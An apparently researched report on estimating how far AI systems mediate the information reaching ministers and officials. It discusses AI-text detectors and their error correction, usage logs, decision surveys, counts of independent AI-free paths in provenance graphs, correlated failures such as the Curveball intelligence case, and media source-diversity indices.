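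Analyzing more memos reduces random error but doesn't correct a wrong assumption. The estimate will be too high if officials start using "meticulous" themselves from reading AI text, and too low if the next model stops using the word and nobody has recalculated the frequencies.

The method also responds only to wording. The estimate barely changed when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct typos and grammar, but when they had it expand a bare outline into a full review, the result counted as AI text. So an official who works out an argument in bullet points and has AI turn them into sentences raises the estimate, while one who asks AI for the argument and writes it up by hand does not.

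### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Many studies instead use a detector, software that classifies each document as human-written or AI-written, and report the share it flags as AI-written. That share needs correcting because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text.

Take a detector with invented error rates that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If the true AI share is *π*, the flagged share *f* is 0.90*π* + 0.02(1 − *π*), which rearranges to

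*π* = (*f* − 0.02) / 0.88.

If the detector flags 20% of a ministry's briefings, about 20.5% are AI-written, because the AI texts it misses roughly offset the human texts it wrongly flags. If it flags 3%, only about 1.1% are AI-written. Out of 1,000 briefings, it would then flag about 10 of the 11 AI-written ones and 20 of the 989 human ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false.

The smaller figure is also sensitive to the detector's false positive rate. If the detector flags 1% of human texts rather than 2%, the 1.1% estimate doubles to 2.2%, and if it flags 3%, the estimate falls to zero. The same changes would move the 20.5% estimate by only about a point. Low shares are therefore the hardest to measure, and government text tends to have them.

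A detector's error rate on test data may not hold for other text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set their main detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human text in a standard test collection. On web pages from before 2022, when AI text was still rare, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The detector may have been reacting to website templates. A ministry could easily run the same check on its own briefings from 2021.

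Measuring how much AI text a detector misses is harder, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI text. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors that each caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text in one test. On texts that people had written with a model, one flagged 94% and the other 34%. Most AI-assisted briefings are probably written this way, so the choice of detector could change a ministry's estimate almost threefold.

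These error rates also make a detector poor evidence that any particular author used AI. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI but has little means of proving it, and an official whose writing was flagged would have the same difficulty.

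### What studies of text have found

Estimates of AI use on government websites vary with the method. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that a detector flagged 10% of English-language web pages in July 2026, and about 1% of pages on .gov domains in that year's samples. Visokay and colleagues ran the same detector, plus a second one for English pages, on the same web archive and corrected for errors. They estimated the AI share at about 24% of all pages in August and 5.8% of .gov pages.

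The correction explains only part of the gap. The two groups also set the detector's threshold in different ways, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text. The lower government figure comes from a small sample, since 0.76% of 669 pages is only about five pages. Pew Research Center, which published the lower figures, found that its detector agreed with a commercial one on 96% of pages, but the two would agree on about 90% by chance because both classify most pages as human. Both studies found much less AI text on government pages than on commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues also found less of it on the web's best-connected sites (11.6%) than on small sites that few others link to (27.5%), so an official who sticks to major institutions and news outlets probably reads less AI text than average.

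Web pages are very different from a minister's briefing. Atkinson and O'Bryan studied somewhat more similar material, 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. They measured the fraction of each document that an AI-text detector flagged. In 2021 this was close to zero for every source. By early 2026 it averaged 5% for the American sources (with a range of uncertainty from 1% to 11%) and 7% for the Chinese ones (2% to 12%). The figure was 10% for *Military Review*, an American army journal, and 13% for China's internet regulator. The detector flagged nothing in releases from the White House science office, but only five of those were from 2026.

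The detector's maker helped pay for that study, and outsiders have done little to test the product in Chinese. Atkinson and O'Bryan also warn that their results may reflect how bureaucracies produce documents more than what senior policymakers use. For example, a press officer might use AI to draft the public version of a policy after the minister has settled it.

Both methods have been applied to United Nations press releases. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), which covers them as a side topic, reports that a detector flagged as many as 20% of country teams' releases from 2024, compared with under 1% in the years before 2022. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used word frequencies to estimate that AI had written or heavily modified 13.7% of the sentences by the third quarter of 2024.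 The two figures need not match, because one is a share of documents and the other a share of sentences. Liang, Zhang and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound, because the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily. But when they tested it on older UN releases, it gave 13.1% when the true share was 10%. If the 2024 estimate was also about three points too high, the real figure may have been nearer 11%, plus any AI text the method missed.

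The high detector count might also come from translation into English. Flagging a translated release is a mistake if the goal is to find out who wrote it, but may be correct when measuring AI mediation, because machine translation counts as AI mediation.

Companies' announcements, which both executives and officials read, contain at least as much AI text. Liang and colleagues estimated the AI share at 24% for one press-release service and 16.5% for another in September 2024. Growth had levelled off by then, either because everyone inclined to use AI already did or because newer models were harder to detect. On the web, however, Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with AI text has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

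Researchers can also read what companies disclose about their AI use. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) compares companies' filings to the American financial regulator from 2017–2022 with those from 2023–2025. Passages about AI grew about sixfold, but passages reporting that the company used it grew only about threefold, so counting mentions would have greatly overestimated the growth in use. Correcting classification errors raised the share of AI passages that report real use by nearly five percentage points, a large change for a share of roughly one in seven.

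The American newspaper audit found AI text mainly in small local outlets, and *Echoes of Automation* (2025) found the heaviest use in local and college media. A regional official who relies on the local paper could therefore see much more AI text than a minister who reads only national papers.

### Usage data

AI use can also be estimated from records of what people do on their screens, rather than from finished documents. In a Pew study of how AI summaries affect what people click on in Google, Chapekis and Lieb (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. On pages without one, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. At those rates, a thousand searches would produce about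 180 summaries, and users would open a cited source from about two of them.

The summaries may not fully explain the lower number of clicks. Google tends to show them for certain kinds of questions, and some of these may need only a short answer anyway. The participants were also ordinary adults, and an analyst preparing a briefing might open more sources. The figures are more than a year and a half old, and AI summaries have probably become more common since.

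Google ranks its ordinary results partly with models trained from data, so AI also affects what people see in searches without a summary. The 18% therefore measures how often people saw AI-generated text, while the share of searches in which AI helped select what they saw would be close to 100%.

An organisation that runs its own AI platform can estimate use better than a browsing panel can, because it can check its logs to see which office submitted which documents and when. The Pentagon's published figures for GenAI.mil are counts of users, but the platform presumably holds much more detailed data. A ministry could, for example, count how many of last month's briefings had an AI session by the same author on the same subject in the two days before the briefing. That would be a reasonable estimate of AI involvement, but not of how much of the AI's output ended up in the briefings. It would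 also miss anyone who used a public chatbot on a personal phone.

### Asking the people who decided

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen ways to track how far AI companies have automated their own research. One is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, how to divide computing power among teams or whether to release a model. For each decision, or type of decision, researchers would tick every statement that applies:

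- AI produced the initial options, and people chose among them.
- AI analysed or combined data, and this informed the decision.
- AI drafted the decision memo or other documents.
- People adopted AI's recommendations without changing them much.
- AI pointed out a risk or concern that changed the decision.

They would then rate how crucial the AI's involvement was and describe how people oversaw it. A company could add these questions to the form that managers already sign to approve a training run, so that managers would answer while they still remember.

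This survey is a proposal and has no results yet. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as low to moderate, mainly because somebody must first define which decisions count and how to assess AI's part in them. They expect companies to treat the answers as highly sensitive because they would reveal strategy. They also acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, that researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations, and that the survey would not show whether the decisions were good.

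A cabinet office could use the questions almost unchanged, since little in them is specific to AI companies. Their great advantage is that they cover influence. No detector or log can show that a warning from AI changed somebody's mind, although people are not always good judges of what changed their own. The list has no option for AI having chosen which evidence people saw, and a government version should add one. Even then, respondents can report only what they know. In the boil-water case, the minister would tick the box for AI analysis because of the AI summary, but would not know that a sentence in the adviser's memo also came from AI, so the survey has to include the adviser.

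Survey researchers have long used a method for asking embarrassing questions that is not part of this proposal but would suit it. Each person privately flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose a ministry asks 1,000 staff whether they have passed off AI text as their own, and 600 say yes. About 500 of them said yes because their coin landed heads. The other 100 come from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, which suggests a rate of 20%. Because the coin flips are private, a yes doesn't reveal whether that person has passed off AI text. The method needs hundreds of respondents, so it would work for a ministry's staff but not for a cabinet.

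### Which AI mediation each method can detect

| What the AI did | Text analysis | Usage data | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected or ranked items | No | Yes, if the system keeps logs | Only if respondents know about it |
| Translated or summarised | Often, unless a person rewrote the result | Yes, if the system keeps logs | Usually |
| Generated a draft | Yes, if much of the wording survives | Yes, but not whether anyone used the draft | Yes, if respondents admit it |
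| Recommended an action | No, apart from AI wording | Yes, but not whether anyone followed it | Yes |
| Framed the question | No, apart from AI wording | Sometimes, if the logs include prompts | Partly, if respondents noticed |

Text analysis is the only method an outsider can use without anyone's cooperation. It is also the easiest to defeat, because an official can lower the estimate just by rewording the text. Logs are harder to manipulate, but they cover only activity within the system that keeps them.

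In the boil-water case, the summariser's log would identify six of the seven statements that the any-step rule counts. The seventh is the sentence about complaints that the adviser copied from the summary. The log would show that the adviser opened the summary but not what they took from it, and one sentence is far too little text for any detector to classify. To find it, someone would have to compare the two documents line by line or ask the adviser, who might not want to say.

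## How many routes from observation to decision avoid AI?

The mediation share counts statements, so it doesn't measure how close a minister is to losing the last information that comes from people alone. Seven of the ten statements about the water would have passed through AI whether or not twenty other officials were ready to phone the minister. Counting the routes that avoid AI would distinguish these two cases. No published source appears to propose such a count for AI, but it is easy to build from graph theory, the mathematics of networks.

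### Nine routes, three of them without AI

An auditor starts with a provenance graph, a diagram of sources, handlers and documents with arrows showing what each passed on to another. The auditor follows the arrows from each raw observation and lists every route that ends at the decision-maker, then deletes every AI system and its arrows and counts the remaining routes, which are the AI-free paths. The boil-water case is small enough to count by hand.

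| Observation | Route to the minister | AI-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory samples | Technician → adviser | Yes |
| Laboratory samples | Technician → AI summariser | No |
| Laboratory samples | Technician → AI summariser → adviser | No |
| Hospital admissions | Hospital director → adviser | Yes |
| Hospital admissions | AI coder → AI summariser | No |
| Hospital admissions | AI coder → AI summariser → adviser | No |
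| Residents' complaints | AI classifier → AI summariser | No |
| Residents' complaints | AI classifier → AI summariser → adviser | No |
| Site visit | Inspector → adviser | Yes |

Removing the coder, the classifier and the summariser breaks six of the nine routes. The laboratory samples, the hospital admissions and the site visit each still have one route that avoids AI, but the complaints have none. All three remaining routes pass through the adviser.

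Suppose the adviser now installs an AI assistant that summarises everything that comes in, including the hospital director's calls. There are still nine routes, but the number that avoid AI falls from three to zero. Under the document rule, the ministry's measured AI use would not change, because the adviser still writes the memo. The any-step figure would rise from seven statements to ten, and the no-path figure from three to ten.

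### Why independent paths are more informative

The raw count is easy to inflate. Suppose the ministry hires a second technician, who tests the same samples and reports to the adviser. The number of AI-free routes rises from three to four, and the minister gains some protection against mistakes by the first technician. But the new route adds no new observation, and if the adviser misreads the laboratory results, the minister still receives the wrong information.

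Suppose instead that the inspector starts phoning the minister as well as reporting to the adviser. The raw count again rises to four, but this time the minister would still hear about the site visit if the adviser were ill, mistaken or dishonest. Counting independent paths, which share no intermediate handler, distinguishes the two cases, because hiring the technician leaves one independent AI-free path while the inspector's call creates a second.

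In a large organisation, the raw count of routes can greatly overstate the number of independent paths. If five collectors each report to the same five analysts, each analyst reports to the same five editors, and every editor reports to one chief of staff, the minister has 125 routes but only one independent path, because every route passes through the chief of staff.

The mathematician Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the largest number of independent paths between two points in a network equals the smallest number of intermediate points whose removal would cut every connection between them. If a minister has three independent paths, removing two people cannot block them all, because each person is on at most one of the three. Less obviously, if three is the maximum number of independent paths, there is always a group of three people whose removal blocks every route. The textbook chapter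 *Connectivity* describes the two numbers as dual aspects of one property.

To apply the theorem to a whole briefing, an auditor can treat all the observations as a single starting point. The theorem does not apply if the minister sees the waterworks in person, because that route has no handler to remove. An adviser who stays in the job but starts reading everything through an AI assistant also counts as removed. The number of independent AI-free paths is therefore also the smallest number of people who would have to do this before the minister had no AI-free path left. That number is one in the water case and would also be one in the organisation with 125 routes.

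The theorem also makes the figure easy to check. If an auditor can name two independent paths, and two people whose absence would block every route, this proves that the number is exactly two.

### The handlers on whom everything depends

A single total doesn't show which observations are at risk. One measure to report alongside it is the share of observations with at least one AI-free path, which is three of four, or 75%, in the water case. Hiring a second technician would rightly leave this share unchanged, because the minister would not learn about anything new. The adviser's assistant would reduce it to zero.

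Another is a list of the handlers that every route passes through. To find them, an auditor deletes each handler in turn and checks whether any route remains. The table below shows the results with the AI systems left in.

| Observation | All routes | AI-free paths | Independent paths, AI included | Handlers on every route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory samples | 3 | 1 | 1 | Technician |
| Hospital admissions | 3 | 1 | 2 | None |
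| Residents' complaints | 2 | 0 | 1 | AI classifier, AI summariser |
| Site visit | 1 | 1 | 1 | Inspector, adviser |
| **All four together** | **9** | **3** | **2** | **None** |

Only the hospital admissions reach the minister by two independent routes, one of which runs through AI. If the adviser forgot the director's phone call, the minister would still read about the admissions in the AI summary. If the ministry scrapped its AI systems and changed nothing else, every remaining route would be AI-free, but the minister would no longer hear about the complaints and would depend entirely on the adviser. A low count of AI-free routes is therefore a reason to add human routes, but not necessarily to remove AI ones.

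The laboratory results have the opposite problem. They reach the minister in both the summary and the memo, which look like two sources but both depend on the technician. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this kind of mistake, known as correlation neglect, in which people treat AI advice as independent of what they already know even when both rest on the same evidence. The model measures the overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given the person's own. In the water case, the summary adds no independent evidence about the samples, but a minister who read both documents would probably feel surer.

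Independence is also a matter of degree. Two routes that share one handler out of five are more independent than two that share four, but neither pair is fully independent. Rohrer, Jabbar and Sterbenz (2012) use a graded measure of path diversity to choose routes through communication networks, and an auditor could grade briefing routes in a similar way.

### The closest published work

Computer security researchers used independent paths for a similar purpose in the 1990s. A computer that needs to authenticate a distant party may have to rely on a chain of intermediaries, each of which vouches for the next. Reiter and Stubblebine (1998), in *Resilient authentication using path independence*, found that using several chains with no intermediary in common seems to increase assurance. They also gave evidence that no efficient method can find the largest set of such chains when the chains' length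 is limited, but a ministry's diagram would be small enough for this not to matter. According to a patent in the same field, *Method for authenticating a channel in large-scale distributed systems*, several paths can share a point of failure and give "a false sense of security".

Among work on AI, *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It draws on more than ten hours of interviews to map how a municipality hires for senior posts and how a commercial AI recruitment tool would fit in. The map labels each step with the person or system that performs it. The paper then compares three ways of installing the tool.

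In the lightest installation, the hiring tool receives applications and removes people who lack a mandatory requirement, and the recruiter and hiring manager score the rest themselves. In a deeper one, the tool does the scoring, and the staff meet to choose a shortlist from its ranking of candidates none of them has assessed. In the deepest, the tool automatically rejects candidates below a cut-off without any meeting, and "no human channel reaches them".

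Brännström and colleagues' analysis depends on whether a human path exists, not on how many there are. Counting AI-free paths would also miss a distinction they draw, because a count shows whether information could arrive without AI but not whether a person had a chance to look at it. A candidate whom the tool ranks too low for an interview has no AI-free path to the hiring manager with or without the meeting, but at the meeting somebody can still open the candidate's answers and object.

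### What counts as AI?

The count is very sensitive to the definition of AI, because one extra AI system can reduce it to zero if every remaining route passes through it. If the adviser's word processor corrects spelling with a language model, a strict reading puts AI on all three remaining routes, so the count is zero. That seems absurd unless the software changes the meaning of the text, for example by changing "now contaminated" to "not contaminated".

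Email filters are harder to dismiss. Most offices run incoming mail through a spam filter, and many of these filters are trained models. Determining which messages arrive is selection in the full sense. If filtering counts as AI involvement, only phone calls, paper and conversation are reliably AI-free. Search ranking raises the same question, because a model determines which old inspection report the adviser sees first.

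AI can also be inside the instrument. Suppose the laboratory buys a sensor that uses a trained model to turn light readings into a bacteria count. The first record of the sample is then AI-made, so no route can avoid AI, however many people handle the record afterwards. An auditor could mark the observation as AI-made at the source and count routes from there. The ministry would still need an older method, such as a technician counting colonies on a plate, to have a route without AI.

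For the recruitment tool, a small change in the definition of AI can determine whether any route avoids it. The tool scores most candidates automatically, but human evaluators assess a minority. Other software then combines the scores and ranks the candidates. Brännström and colleagues label the combining and ranking as AI, along with a step that scores answers by fixed rules. Under that labelling, every candidate's assessment passes through AI before it reaches the recruiter. If only trained models count as AI, and the software merely adds and sorts scores, the human evaluators' assessments reach the recruiter without passing through AI.

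A ministry could reasonably publish two counts of the routes that avoid AI: a strict count that excludes any route with an AI step, and a second that allows AI steps whose effects the user can see and undo. In the water case, these counts might be zero and three.

### Routes that nobody uses

An auditor judging a past decision, such as the one to intercept the Chinese ship, should ignore routes that nobody used in time. For planning, an unused route has some value if it would work when needed, and the only way to find out is to try it. The director's phone number may have changed, or the adviser may have forgotten how to read a laboratory report. A ministry could switch off its summariser for a day twice a year and see what still reaches the minister.

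The recruitment tool has the reverse problem. It does use its human route, but a recruiter who knows this still cannot tell from the results whether a person or a model scored a given candidate.

An AI-free path can also run through someone AI has already influenced, such as the adviser, who reads the AI summary before writing the memo. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes that the AI and the human assess a case separately, that a procedure combine their judgments, and that a human approve the final choice. The paper finds that, in almost all practical applications with trained decision-makers such as dermatologists, this works better than showing people the AI's advice first. A diagnosis is a more clearly defined task than a memo about water, but the ministry could get some of the benefit at no extra cost if the adviser wrote the memo before opening the summary.

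The diagram may be wrong. Brännström and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who lets friends through, so that a candidate who seems to have passed the selection meeting really came by another route. Ministers also get information informally, such as a text message from a cousin in the affected town. Leaving informal human contacts out of the diagram makes the count of AI-free routes too low, and leaving out undisclosed AI use makes it too high.

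### How much a route can carry, and how fast

Counting routes treats a two-minute phone call and a 200-page report as equal. The max-flow min-cut theorem, a more general version of Menger's theorem, accounts for the difference. An auditor gives each handler a capacity, such as the number of items that person can read properly in a day. The most that can get through equals the smallest total capacity of any group of handlers whose removal would block every route.

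Suppose the technician sends the adviser 40 results a day, the hospital director and the inspector each send five items a day, and the adviser can handle 30 items a day. The AI-free routes can then carry at most 30 of the 50 items. Adding a second technician would lengthen the adviser's queue without raising that limit.

The complaints are a bigger problem. If residents send 2,000 a day, nobody in the ministry can read them all, which is presumably why it bought the classifier. But a clerk could read 100 chosen at random and report directly to the minister. That would give the complaints an AI-free path and the minister a second independent one. The sample would be large enough to estimate the share of complaints that mention illness to within about 10 percentage points, but poor for finding rare, important complaints. If five of the 2,000 described someone dumping chemicals in the reservoir,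 the clerk would have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of them.

A route also has to deliver information in time. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the 2005 official inquiry into American intelligence on Iraq's weapons, describes one that did not. In September 2002 a senator asked the intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, on Iraq's weapons within three weeks, though such estimates normally take several months. The agencies disagreed about whether Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Their expert committee on nuclear questions could have reviewed the dispute, but despite several attempts to convene it, it did not meet on the tubes in the weeks before the agencies settled the text. The Commission does not know whether the committee would have changed the conclusion, but thinks it might at least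 have made the disagreement clearer.

Deadlines complicate the mathematics as well. In a diagram with times on the arrows, a route works only if each handover happens after the one before it. According to *Temporal Variants of Menger's Theorem*, only some forms of the theorem still hold under this condition. A minister with three independent routes that meet the deadline still cannot lose them all through two absences. But the number of absences needed to cut the minister off may now be larger than the number of independent routes, so counting those routes gives a cautious estimate of the absences needed.

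### Separate routes that fail together

Two routes can share no handler and still make the same mistake. Software engineers have studied this problem for decades, because one way to make software reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and use the majority's answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The method works best if independently written programs also fail independently.

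Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

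Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, we would expect only about 127 tests with two or more failures, given the programs' individual failure rates. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be explained by chance.

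About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and programs from the two universities shared failures. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

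Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from a single problem and from programs of about 1,000 lines or fewer. They also said that using several versions of a program might still help, but less than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had done.

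The same thing could easily happen with the water. Two technicians who have never met might both take their samples just after the pumps have flushed the pipes, and both would tell the minister that the water was clean, even if they reported separately. Human routes can clearly share mistakes in this way. Whether different AI models do too is a separate question.

Decision-makers will rarely discover such a shared weakness through experience. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. Briefings raise a similar difficulty. Suppose each of two routes is wrong once in 1,000 briefings, and a minister gets 250 briefings a year. If the errors are independent, both routes will be wrong together about once in 4,000 years.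 If a tenth of each route's errors have a cause that affects both, that rises to about once in 40 years. No ministry can wait long enough to tell which is true, so it has to look for shared causes directly, for instance by asking when and where each technician took the samples. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers already search for common causes of failure instead of trusting separate designs to differ.

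### Almost 100 reports from one source

American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants is a documented case of repetition being mistaken for corroboration. According to the WMD Commission, the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which collects intelligence from human sources, issued almost 100 reports about the plants between January 2000 and September 2001. All of them came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. A foreign intelligence service had questioned him and refused to give the Americans direct access. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate relied largely on these reports in concluding with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons.

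A provenance graph would have shown almost 100 routes, presumably free of AI, but only one independent path. Reading the reports one at a time made the evidence look more independent than it was. The Commission found that a daily series of items on one topic in the President's Daily Brief seemed like confirming evidence even when every item came from the same source. With CIA reports, analysts often could not tell whether a series came from one person or several. An agency could fix this without revealing the source's identity by giving each source a fixed code and printing it on every report from that source.

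Three people besides Curveball had each supplied one report about mobile plants, and analysts took these as corroboration. One of the three later retracted the story. Defense HUMINT had declared another a fabricator five months before the Estimate, but it never withdrew the report, and analysts kept using it. Both of these sources, like Curveball, had reported through Defense HUMINT, which thought it had no duty to check the information it passed on from Curveball. The four apparent sources therefore provided at most two independent paths.

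Sharing intelligence between countries can produce the same illusion on a larger scale. In circular reporting, several intelligence services unknowingly rely on one source and then exchange their reports, so the reports seem to confirm one another. At least two foreign services had information from Curveball. The Commission considers the extensive sharing of intelligence and analysis one reason Western services seemed to agree that Iraq was a more serious threat than it turned out to be.

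Curveball's reports about biological weapons also influenced judgements about chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the Commission that the chemical weapons analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports pushed them the other way, because a country that was making and hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. A provenance graph could easily have missed this link, since the reports made the analysts more confident that Iraq had a chemical programme without giving them any particular claim about chemical weapons.

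## Do source-diversity indices from media studies carry over?

A minister who reads ninety-nine lines of an AI summary and one line from an inspector has two routes to information but relies almost entirely on one, and counting the routes misses that imbalance. Media researchers have measured this kind of imbalance for decades, because a country can have fifty newspapers and still get most of its news from one owner. A ministry could apply their short formulas to a briefing without new research, but it would also have to decide what counts as a source, which is harder.

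### What media researchers measure

The communications scholar Philip Napoli, in *Deconstructing the Diversity Principle* (1999), distinguished source diversity (who produces and owns the news), content diversity (the range of topics and viewpoints in it) and exposure diversity (the range that people read or watch). A country can have one without the others. For example, ten newspapers with ten owners may print the same agency story, and a reader with access to all ten may open only one.

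Dragomir (2026) explains in *Who Owns the Answer* that research on media diversity began with the worry that the power to shape public opinion is a form of political power, and that too much of it in a few hands undermines self-government. Media researchers therefore ask whether citizens hear from enough independent sources, whereas a competition authority would ask whether one company can raise prices. Citizens may hear from too few sources even where the news is free to read. The worry also applies to a minister, with some changes. A citizen can buy a different newspaper, but other people assemble the minister's briefing, so whoever dominates it has more power over the minister than any newspaper has over its readers.

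In its *Measurement framework for media plurality* (2015), the British communications regulator Ofcom starts from consumption, because the number of available sources does not show how much anyone uses them and so is of limited use on its own. A ministry should do the same, since the technician's full report may sit in a shared folder that the minister never opens.

Content is harder to measure than consumption because somebody has to classify it. A February 2025 discussion paper listed in Ofcom's *Attitudes to news* used language software to label the topic of every news article that a sample of people read in one month of 2021. The same software could label the statements in a year of briefings, but a topic label would not show whether two statements about the hospital disagreed.

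### From shares to an effective number

All the common indices start from shares. If source *i* supplies a fraction *p*ᵢ of what somebody reads, the fractions add up to 1. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ *p*ᵢ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index equals the chance that two statements drawn at random, with replacement, come from the same source. It is 1 when there is one source and 0.1 when ten sources contribute equally. Competition lawyers calculate it from percentages, so their version runs up to 10,000, and a market with shares of 50, 20, 20 and 10 percent scores 3,400.

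The effective number of sources is 1 divided by this sum. It is the number of equally used sources that would give the same concentration as the actual ones, which makes it easier to interpret than the index itself. A score of 3,400 corresponds to about 2.9 equal competitors.

Shannon entropy comes from the mathematics of communication and measures how uncertain one would be about the source of a randomly chosen statement:

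*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Raising *e* to the power *H* turns entropy into an effective number too, one that gives small sources more weight than the squared-shares version does. If one source supplies 91% of a briefing and nine others supply 1% each, the effective number is 1.21 by squared shares and 1.65 by entropy. An auditor who worries about a dominant source would prefer squared shares, while one who wants the index to give more weight to a lone dissenting source might prefer entropy.

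The water briefing has ten statements, and an auditor can group them in at least three sensible ways.

| Grouping of the ten statements | Shares | Sum of squares | Effective number (squares) | Effective number (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By observation | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.57 | 3.72 |
| By document read | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| By whether AI handled the statement | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.72 | 1.84 |

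The minister therefore has between 1.7 and 3.6 effective sources, depending on the unit, while the choice of formula changes the result by at most 0.15. Much of the gap between units comes from the number of groups. There are four observations but only two documents, so the effective number of documents cannot exceed 2. The documents are the most even of the three groupings, at 96% of their maximum (1.92 out of 2), while the observations reach only 89% of theirs. An official who wanted a reassuring figure could truthfully report either 3.57 sources, by counting observations, or 96% evenness, by counting documents.

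The last row has a more serious defect, because the index treats "AI" and "no AI" as interchangeable labels. It gives 1.72 whether AI handled seven statements or three. If a ministry that used no AI started using it for half its statements, the effective number would rise from 1 to 2, and AI adoption would look like a gain in diversity. The mediation share better measures how much passed through AI, and the indices are better reserved for comparing sources with one another.

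### Weighing how different the sources are

Squared shares and entropy both assume that any two sources are completely different. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, relaxed that assumption in *A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society* (2007). Stirling's index includes a distance *d*ᵢⱼ between each pair of sources, usually from 0 for identical sources to 1 for entirely different ones:

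*D* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ^*α* (*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ)^*β*, summed over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*.

The exponents *α* and *β* let the user emphasise distance or balance. *D* is the average distance between two randomly drawn statements when both exponents are 1 and each pair is counted in both orders. If every distance is also 1, *D* equals 1 minus the sum of squares, which is 0.72 for the four water observations.

But some of those observations are more alike than others. Laboratory samples and the site visit both examine the water supply, while hospital admissions and complaints both come from people who may have fallen ill. Suppose an auditor gives each of these two pairs a distance of 0.5 and leaves the other four pairs at 1. The index *D* falls from 0.72 to 0.60, and the effective number, 1/(1 − *D*), falls from 3.57 to 2.5. If the auditor thinks the pairs are more alike and chooses 0.2, the effective number is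 2.1.

The formula doesn't determine whether 0.5 or 0.2 is the right distance. This is a weakness, but leaving the distances out doesn't avoid the judgment, because it amounts to setting every distance to 1.

### The FCC's index and the community college

In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used such an index to decide where one company could own both newspapers and broadcasting stations. Its Diversity Index adapted the HHI to local news. The FCC weighted each medium using a consumer survey: 33.8% for broadcast television, 24.9% for radio, 20.2% for daily newspapers, 12.5% for the internet and 8.6% for weekly newspapers. Within each medium, it gave every outlet an equal share. It then added up each owner's weighted shares across all media, squared each total and summed the squares.

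New York had 23 television stations, so the index gave each a 4.3% share of television. ABC owned one of them and four radio stations, which gave it 3.12% of the whole market, 1.45% from television and 1.67% from radio. Towns with five television stations scored 911 on average, about the same as a market with eleven equal owners. A merger between a newspaper and a television station in such a town would raise the score by 223, to about the level of a market with nine equal owners.

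Giving each outlet within a medium an equal share produced strange results. A television station run by Dutchess Community College was assigned 1.5% of the New York market, slightly more than the 1.4% assigned to the New York Times Company's newspaper and radio station together. In *FCC Media Ownership Analysis Fundamentally Flawed*, Consumer Reports complained that the index made New York look like a market with 27 equal-sized competitors.

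A federal appeals court sent the ownership limits back to the FCC for better justification, in a judgment that a later Department of Justice filing dates to 24 June 2004. The judges accepted the HHI in principle as a starting point but objected to the FCC's inputs. The FCC had used survey data to weight television against radio, but refused to use such data to weight one station against another, arguing that audiences might change their habits and that a station could easily change how much news it carried. The court replied that the first argument had not stopped the FCC from using survey data to compare whole media, and that the FCC had no evidence of stations regularly making such radical changes to their content.

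The judges also rejected the weight the FCC gave the internet. The FCC had left out cable television because it doubited that cable carried much independent local news, and the court thought the same doubt applied online. In the evidence before the court, 62% of internet users got local news from newspapers' websites and 39% from television stations' websites. A newspaper's website mostly repeats the newspaper, so the FCC was counting one newsroom as two sources. An index of briefings would make the same error if it counted the AI summary and the technician's report it relies on as two sources.

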